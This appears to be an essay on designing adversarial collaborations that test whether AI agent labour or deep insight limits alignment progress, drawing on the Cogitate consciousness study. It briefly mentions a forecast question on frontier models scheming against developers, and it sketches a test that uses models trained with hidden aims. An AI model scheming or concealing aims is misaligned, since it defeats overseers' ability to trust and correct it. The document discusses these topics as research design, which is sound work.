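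> By 31 January 2027, the two sides agree on twenty pairs of alignment milestones. Each pair has one milestone that the insight side calls deep and one it calls routine, and both sides expect the two to take equally long at the pace of 2026. A milestone counts if someone meets its written standard by 31 December 2028 and an independent group confirms the result by 30 June 2029. The answer is yes if the number of deep milestones that count is at least half the number of routine ones that count. The question is void if fewer than eight routine milestones count, or if fewer than two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI confirm that they used at least ten times as many agent-hours for alignment research in 2028 as in 2026.

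Ten times the labour makes research 5.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75, and 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.2. If the higher value applies to routine milestones and the lower one to deep milestones, researchers should reach roughly a quarter as many deep milestones as routine ones. If labour helps both kinds equally, they should reach about as many of each. A yes therefore counts against the insight view and a no against the volume view. If the chance of a yes is 15% under the insight view and 60% under the volume view, the question gives 0.16 bits of information, provided it isn't void.

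A stronger model would help with both lists, so there is much less need to hold capability fixed. Laboratories might still assign nearly all their agents to the routine problems, because those are easier to score. Developers should therefore report roughly how they divided the agent-hours, and the question should also be void if the deep milestones received less than a quarter of the combined hours spent on the two lists. Developers who refuse to publish these numbers could give them privately to the person resolving the question, who would announce only whether the numbers met each threshold.

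The insight side will find it hard to write twenty deep milestones that someone could reach in two years. If it can write only eight pairs, the question is still usable with a lower minimum for routine milestones, but chance will affect the result more.

### How many works a solution needs

Cole and Cole asked whose work the best physicists relied on. For alignment, collaborators can ask a panel to divide up the credit for a solution:

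> When the first of ten listed alignment problems is solved, will three works get at least half the credit? In January 2027, the two sides list the problems and write a standard for solving each. A problem counts as solved if at least five of seven panel members agree by 31 December 2028 that someone has met its standard. Each side then nominates up to twenty works that contributed to the first solution, and an assistant removes names, employers and any sign of whether AI did the work. Each panel member divides 100 points among the works. The answer is yes if the three highest average scores total at least 50. If no listed problem is solved by the deadline, the question is void.

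A yes would be evidence against the view that progress is the sum of many small contributions, and a no would be evidence against the view that it comes from a few large ideas. But a yes wouldn't count against the view that large ideas drive progress and more attempts produce more of them. To test that view, the collaborators also need to know how many attempts preceded the three works, and laboratories may not have kept count. If the chance of a yes is 75% on the insight view and 45% on the volume view, then once someone has solved a problem, the answer gives 0.07 bits of information about which view is right.

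The result depends on what counts as one work, since an AI laboratory could report a thousand experiments in one paper or in fifty. Before anyone assigns points, the panel should split papers that contain several results that could each stand alone, and merge papers that report one result in pieces. If there are too many papers for the panel to read, letting each side nominate works makes the panel more likely to consider obscure contributions. Removing names helps less, because specialists will recognise any famous paper. People also tend to remember the final step in a solution and forget the work that made it possible, so the panel should vote within three months of agreeing that a problem is solved.

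A list made up only of problems where people can check the research by experiment or formal methods would favour the volume side. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating this kind of research, and these problems are the easiest for a panel to declare solved.

### Whether developers adopt a method that AI invented

> The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2028, at least three of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI have each released a model trained with the same alignment method, and an AI system was the first to propose that method. The method must have at least one essential part that two specialists cannot find in any earlier publication, and the AI's dated output must be the earliest record of that part. A developer may confirm its use of the method publicly, or privately to the person resolving the question.

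Without the requirement for a new part, a new combination of known techniques would count, and both sides already expect agents to produce useful combinations. The two sides might then forecast 75% and 85%, so the result would provide only 0.01 bits of expected information about which side is right. With the requirement, they might forecast 15% and 40%, which raises that to 0.06 bits.

A yes would be strong evidence against the claim that AI can't supply new ideas. It would be weaker evidence against the claim that alignment needs a few deep ideas, because developers can adopt a new method that doesn't address the hardest problems. A no would be weak evidence against the volume side, since a good method from late 2028 might not reach three developers until 2030.

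Secrecy is the main threat to this question. Arb Research's survey of the field's agendas lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", and developers may also be reluctant to tell competitors what works. A false yes is possible too, because developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so a method could spread through fashion. A yes should therefore require that at least two of the three developers have compared models trained with and without the method and found that it helped.

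### Whether respected people change their minds

The 2023 project's question about five alignment researchers moved only the group that trusted them. Each side should therefore choose people whose judgement its own members would follow:

> In January 2027, each side names five of its members. All ten privately tell the person resolving the question what probability they give the volume-bottleneck view, using a definition both sides have approved. They do so again in December 2028. The answer is yes if the median change is at least ten percentage points towards that view. Anyone who doesn't reply the second time counts as unchanged.

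A yes counts against the insight view, and a median change of ten points in the other direction counts against the volume view. Private answers reduce the influence of employers and fashion but don't remove it, because people can sincerely adopt the opinions of those around them. Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest that eminent people affect what others are willing to work on, so the judgments of ten respected researchers may not be independent.

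With chances of 30% and 55%, this question gives 0.05 bits. Even that overstates its value if the collaborators register the other questions too, because the ten people will mostly react to the same milestones and methods. The question is useful mainly for revealing evidence that the other questions missed, so the participants should explain in writing why they changed their views.

### Questions that are too weak to use

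Of the five questions above, only the one about paired milestones reaches 0.1 bits, the minimum suggested earlier for an experiment that costs money. The other four are worth registering only if specialists will judge them cheaply. Collaborators would learn almost nothing from several other questions that look relevant.

Counts of AI-written alignment papers measure the amount of labour, which neither side disputes. Citation counts are little better, because when far more papers are published, citations shift towards work that is already famous. Disruption scores would be even worse, because an AI system that writes longer reference lists would change the scores without changing the research.

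Forecasts of faster AI research have a similar limitation. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites a survey in which experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI research and development would become three times as fast by 2029. The outcome would help show whether the extra labour had arrived, but not whether it had helped alignment. The essay itself forecasts the order in which research areas will become ten times as fast. Nobody could resolve that forecast without first agreeing how to measure progress in alignment.

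Other forecast questions concern misbehaviour by AI systems. One is whether a leading Western laboratory or a recognised auditor will confirm, between February 2026 and the end of 2027, that a frontier model has schemed against its developers. A confirmed case would show that alignment work is still needed, which people on both sides already believe.

Asking what will happen to a research programme if its leader leaves the field, as an alignment version of Planck's remark, would do little to settle the disagreement. Almost anything could follow one departure, and both sides would be able to explain it. Azoulay and colleagues needed 452 deaths and thousands of subfields to detect a rise of 8.6%.

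## Writing the agreement and judging the result

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of Cogitate, one of the most thorough adversarial collaborations so far. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain. For years, each side had gathered evidence for its own theory without testing it directly against the other. Their agreement is a good model for most of what an alignment agreement needs, and the arguments after publication show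 what it lacked.

### Signatories and a neutral body

A result carries the most weight when the signatories can concede on behalf of their side. Cogitate's signatories included Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, who had led the development of the two theories. If someone less prominent signs, the rest of that side can say they never accepted the test. But the 2023 collaboration on AI risk showed that people who start out almost certain change their views very little, so good signatories hold their view strongly while still giving the opposing view at least a 5% or 10% chance.

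The scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* advised choosing opponents who are curious and willing to learn, and including junior researchers, who are often less committed to a theory and can do much of the analysis. If a theory's leading supporters refuse to take part, organisers can approach their less invested collaborators.

The neutral body, or arbiter, keeps the documents and the hidden answers, supervises the tests, settles disputes and follows up with people who miss deadlines. Three people in the survey had been arbiters. One kept herself blind to which experimental condition was which until she had finished the analysis and written up the results. Arbiters sometimes moved the two sides into separate email threads to negotiate with each alone.

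Almost everyone who understands alignment research has an opinion about it, so complete neutrality is unrealistic. A university group or a forecasting organisation could do the work if both sides can veto its staff and if they pay its whole fee before the tests begin.

### When a laboratory tests its own models

In both of Anthropic's 2026 studies, the company's researchers chose the problems, ran the agents and wrote up the results. Anthropic also sells the model it tested and hopes to hand much of its alignment research to AI. Both papers reported results that were awkward for the company, which is reassuring, but a sceptic can't know which problems it tried and dropped. Some researchers on the insight side also have a stake in the outcome, because they have built careers on approaches that cheap AI labour might overtake.

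Cogitate's answer was to keep the theories' proponents away from data collection and analysis, which is harder than it sounds. A web page with the same title as the paper (ARC-COGITATE, 2025) lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a lead investigator at Wisconsin, one of the sites that recorded from patients' brains. Other people collected and analysed the Wisconsin data, so her two roles aren't evidence of bias, but they show why an agreement should say exactly which tasks an interested person may do.

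When a laboratory supplies the agents, these terms would remove most of the conflict:

- The laboratory provides a fixed version of the model and a fixed amount of computing power, and can't change either after signing.
- Its staff may repair technical faults, but they don't suggest ideas, choose among attempts or grade.
- The neutral body receives a copy of every run as it happens, so nobody can leave out failures.
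- The neutral body runs the final test on its own machines.
- If an AI model helps with the grading, it comes from a different company.
- The laboratory has thirty days to ask for the removal of details that would help someone cause harm, but it can't block publication.

INTREPID, a second collaboration on theories of consciousness, adds another safeguard. According to its protocol, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a laboratory in Jena with no stake in the outcome repeats the experiment, and each laboratory writes its own analysis code. Repeating an alignment experiment in full may be too expensive, but having two teams analyse the same logs separately costs very little.

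### Wording the question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description.

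Someone with consistent beliefs can give very different answers to these two questions. In an example close to titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The expert's best prediction of the panel's vote is the weighted average, 35%, if the institute scores answers by squared error, but 20% if it scores them by absolute error.

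A footnote in the report described another question, about the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". At least one respondent, an experienced superforecaster, later said he had misread the question. The institute corrected its text, but nobody can now tell which question the other respondents had in mind. The institute sensibly asked about votes because they can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. titotal recommends asking experts for both their own belief and a prediction that can be scored.

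When a panel resolves an alignment question, its graders may misjudge whether there was progress. Suppose a participant gives agents a 10% chance of making real progress on a problem, and expects graders to recognise real progress 90% of the time and to see progress that isn't there 5% of the time. The participant should then forecast a 13.5% chance that the graders will report progress. The agreement should record both the 10% and the 13.5%, because the gap between them measures how much the participant distrusts the graders.

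Before anyone signs the agreement, the organisers can ask five people who had no part in writing the draft to restate its question and judge a few invented results by its terms. If any two of them disagree, the draft needs rewording.

### Probabilities and the assumptions behind them

INTREPID compares three theories, and its protocol includes a table of each theory's predictions and the confidence attached to each. In one experiment, a moving pattern makes a face at the edge of a person's vision fade from awareness. The person then either looks towards the face or keeps still while the display moves so that the eye receives the same image. The experiment tests whether the face reappears sooner when the person looks towards it than when the display moves.

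| Theory | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Sooner | High |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Sooner or no change | Medium |
| Integrated information theory | Sooner or no change | Low |

Only the active inference theory makes a direct prediction here, since it holds that what people see changes only when they actively look or attend. The other two need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how eye movements make people more alert, so their predictions are made with less confidence.

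Words such as "high" and "low" don't show that the experiment can hurt the active inference theory much more than it can help it. If active inference gives "sooner" a 90% chance and integrated information theory gives it 50%, that result favours active inference by only 1.8 to 1, while any other result would count against it by 5 to 1.

Participants in an alignment collaboration should give their forecasts as numbers and write down the assumptions behind them. If someone's 10% forecast assumes that agents can't reach the target by a shortcut, the agreement should say so and require the neutral body to look for shortcuts afterwards. The forecaster can then blame a shortcut for an unwelcome result only if the neutral body finds one.

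### What each result will mean

The most useful part of the Cogitate agreement is a diagram in its protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The diagram lists the possible results of each test and colours them green if they would support a theory, red if they would count against it, and yellow if they would count against it but might reflect a weakness in the methods. The theories' proponents endorsed the predictions before the data existed.

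The experiment itself was simple. Ferrante and colleagues showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, in different orientations, for between half a second and one and a half seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors around the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the brain in 34 epilepsy patients. The main results were these:

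| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which regions hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex held the type of picture, but at most a faint trace of its orientation | The back of the brain held both, as predicted |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared, but the predicted second response when it vanished was missing | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout, as predicted |
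| Which regions act in step? | The registered measure found no link with the prefrontal cortex, but an exploratory measure did | The predicted link within the back of the brain was brief when it should have lasted |

The missing second response was the strongest evidence against workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Ferrante and colleagues could rule out insensitive equipment because they detected second responses in visual areas and strong prefrontal responses when the same pictures appeared.

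The biggest problem for integrated information theory was that the link between regions was brief. The equipment is a more plausible excuse here, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Some of the registered standards were too lenient. Integrated information theory passed the second test although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture lasted. It passed because the agreement required this pattern for just one feature of the pictures. Activity at the back of the brain reflected a face's orientation only briefly, even though people presumably kept seeing which way the face was turned.

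The agreement also didn't specify how much a failure on one prediction should count against a success on another, though it gave some predictions more weight than others. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give an overall verdict and called for a quantitative method of combining evidence. Registered probabilities would have provided one. If proponents of workspace theory had given the second response an 80% chance and proponents of the rival theory had given it 20%, the absence of that response would have counted 4 to 1 against workspace theory.

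### Dates and amendments

Cogitate's planners first met in March 2018, and the paper appeared in April 2025. A study of brains can take seven years because brains don't change in that time, but an alignment collaboration that took as long would report on models that nobody had used for years. A more suitable timetable is two months for drafting the agreement, three for the experiment, and two for analysis and publication. If the sides can't agree on the wording within two months, they probably need a different question.

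Researchers nearly always discover problems once they start, so the agreement needs a rule for changes. For the brain scans and the magnetic recordings, Ferrante and colleagues used a third of the data to improve their methods, registered the changes, and then ran the final analysis on the remaining two-thirds. An alignment collaboration can improve its methods on a practice problem in the same way. INTREPID has a good rule for later changes. Its laboratories and the leaders of all three theories must agree to any change, and they add it to the public record with a date and a reason.

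Ferrante and colleagues still departed from their plan in places. They had planned to study links only between electrodes that showed a certain level of activity, but relaxed this rule because so few electrodes met it. Supporters of integrated information theory objected that the looser rule brought in irrelevant sites and weakened the test of their prediction. Ferrante and colleagues replied that the strict rule gave similar results. An agreement can prevent much of this kind of argument by requiring researchers to publish the results of the original plan alongside those of any changed version.

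INTREPID also asks people not to judge the outcome until all its experiments have finished, because each experiment tests one theory more directly than the others. This is fair, but collaborators could use the rule to postpone bad news indefinitely. Those who adopt it should set a date for judging whatever results they have by then.

### Scores and stakes

The Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.49.

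Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10% and says so expects a score of 0.09. Saying 0% would raise the expected score to 0.10, and saying 30% would raise it to 0.13.

The Brier score has two weaknesses for this dispute. First, it hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a breakthrough happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.9998, although the first forecaster thought the breakthrough was a hundred times as likely. Likelihood ratios are better for such questions. Second, it needs many questions to separate forecasters who give similar probabilities. If the true chance is always 40%, someone who says 40% needs nearly 400 independent questions before their expected lead over someone who says 50% is twice its standard error.

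Collaborators can use the score to set a fair bet. Ines and Viktor, the invented pair from the discussion of scoring, gave agents a 22% and a 58% chance of solving a hard problem. Suppose they agree that whoever scores worse pays the other $10,000 times the difference between their scores. Ines pays $4,320 if the agents succeed, and Viktor pays $2,880 if they fail. By their own forecasts, each expects to gain $1,296, so both have a reason to accept.

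A bet on the result doesn't have to be for money. In 1998 the philosopher David Chalmers bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch a crate of wine that science would not find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), Koch conceded on stage in New York and handed over a bottle of Madeira. Both men had helped plan Cogitate, whose first results supported the concession.

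The bet was easy to settle because continued disagreement meant that Chalmers had won. The same default would distort a bet on whether the field will agree that AI agents have solved a deep alignment problem, because the insight side could win by continuing to disagree. Such a bet therefore needs a standard for a yes that the losing side can't block.

### Publication and the reaction

In Cogitate's paper, the neutral team discussed the results first, and then each theory's supporters added their own interpretation. Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results were evidence for their claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They suggested that the link between regions that the study failed to find might exist at lower frequencies, or that more electrodes would have detected it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theory's supporters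 also published their own reading of the data.

The harshest criticism came from people who hadn't signed the agreement. The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper in 2023 and doubted that it tested the theories meaningfully. Lau then helped write an open letter in which 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Another critic, the psychologist Joel Snyder, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

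The critics' objection about the fundamental claims has some merit. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each theory's predictions about where and when consciousness appears in the brain, and that a theorist could revise those details and keep the mathematical core. An alignment agreement should state in advance which parts of each view the test can't challenge. For example, if a result would count only against the claim that AI can't supply new ideas, the agreement should say so.

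The sides should know in advance what they will do next if a result falls into the yellow category. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Koch and Tononi, describes further tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can place electrodes much more densely in animals, which could settle whether Cogitate had too few.

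### If nobody changes their mind

Isch, Clark and Tetlock's survey is the best evidence on what people take away from adversarial collaborations. About a third of participants said that someone's beliefs had changed. But the evidence is thin, because only 29 of the 87 people contacted replied, and the survey relied on memory instead of measuring beliefs before and after the collaborations.

Nobody in the survey said that the results favoured their opponent. Five people complained that their opponent hadn't changed their position enough. These answers may partly reflect who chose to reply, but they also suggest that people judge even a jointly designed experiment in their own favour. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents would take part in another adversarial collaboration, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

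People can reasonably keep nearly the same estimate after a result if they expected it or if the test was weak. Their final estimates should therefore be compared with the changes they agreed to in advance. If Ines agreed to go from 20% to 64% after a success but stays at 20%, either she has found a flaw in the test or she never believed the probabilities she signed, and she should have to say which.

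According to Nautilus, Kahneman thought adversarial collaborations were worth running even if the adversaries don't change their minds, because onlookers might. Nobody appears to have measured whether onlookers did so after Cogitate. Lau said his impression was that the results had not affected the theories, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the study "a tremendous piece of work".

An alignment collaboration could measure whether its result changes the minds of researchers who belong to neither side. Before the experiment, the organisers would ask sixty such researchers how likely they think it is that alignment research is limited by volume. After the experiment they would ask all sixty again, a random half just before they see the result and the other half just after. The difference between the halves would show the effect of the result, separate from the effect of new models and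 other news. If the researchers' estimates move much less than the registered probabilities imply, the test has failed to persuade the people it was for, and the organisers should ask them why.

### A sample agreement

The terms below are for one hypothetical question. The neutral body is called "the registrar", and the budget is based on about $22 per agent-hour, the price in Anthropic's April study.

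| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Signatories | Ines, for the insight-bottleneck view, and Viktor, for the volume-bottleneck view |
| Question | Will AI agents invent a method that reveals the hidden aims of language models? |
| Reasons | Ines: a method built around aims that agents can imagine will miss the kinds they can't. Viktor: among thousands of methods, some will work on aims their inventors never considered. |
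| Agents | One named model, in a fixed version, works for 10,000 agent-hours between 1 March and 31 May 2027, at a cost of up to $220,000. The agents choose one method to submit. Nobody gives them ideas. |
| Test | Ines proposes fifteen kinds of aim that no published study has used. The registrar picks ten at random, trains one model to have each, and trains ten more models without hidden aims. The agents never see these twenty models or any scores on them. |
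| Yes | The method picks the right aim from a list of twenty for at least eight of the ten models, and reports a hidden aim in no more than one of the others. Anything less is a no. |
| Check | Before the agents start, the registrar confirms that each of the ten models acts on its aim in at least 90% of the situations designed to reveal it, and replaces any that doesn't. |
| Void | The agents complete fewer than 9,000 hours, or gain access to the test models. |
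| Forecasts | The chance of a yes is 10% if Ines's view is right and 70% if Viktor's is. Ines's own forecast is 22% and Viktor's is 58%. |
| Meaning | After a yes, Ines raises the probability she gives the volume view from 20% to 64%, and Viktor raises his from 80% to 97%. After a no, Ines goes down to 8% and Viktor to 57%. |
| Excuses given up | After a yes, Ines won't say the problem was easy. After a no, Viktor won't say that more hours or a newer model would have succeeded, though he may propose a new test. |
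| Amendments | Both signatories and the registrar sign and date any change before the final test. Nobody may change anything afterwards. |
| Disputes | The registrar decides within fourteen days and publishes the reasons. |
| Stakes | The signatory with the worse Brier score gives $10,000 times the difference to a charity that the other chooses. |
| Publication | The registrar publishes this page on signing. By 31 July 2027 it publishes the result, every run, and 500 words from each signatory. Nobody has a veto. |

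Before signing, Ines should ask herself whether people already did the hard part when they decided to look for hidden aims. If she thinks they did, her 10% is too low, and she should say so now.

### Signs that an agreement is failing

Some warning signs appear during drafting. The two forecasts may converge as the wording gets more precise, which usually means the sides disagreed about a vague phrase and have nothing to bet on. One side may keep asking for exceptions that all protect it from the same result. A signatory may be unable to name any result that would embarrass them.

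Later on, the organisers should worry if most requests for changes come after people have seen early results, if logs reach the registrar late or with gaps, or if a signatory starts telling others that the test was never very important. Missing a deadline matters more here than in most research, because a newer model can make the question pointless in the meantime.

The registrar's best response is to stop the work, ask both sides to restate their forecasts in writing, and continue only if those forecasts still differ. Either side may leave, but its forecasts and reasons for leaving stay on the public record. Isch, Clark and Tetlock found only one abandoned collaboration to contact, and they suspect that others never became public. A published record of even a failed agreement would therefore be useful to the next people who try to write one.
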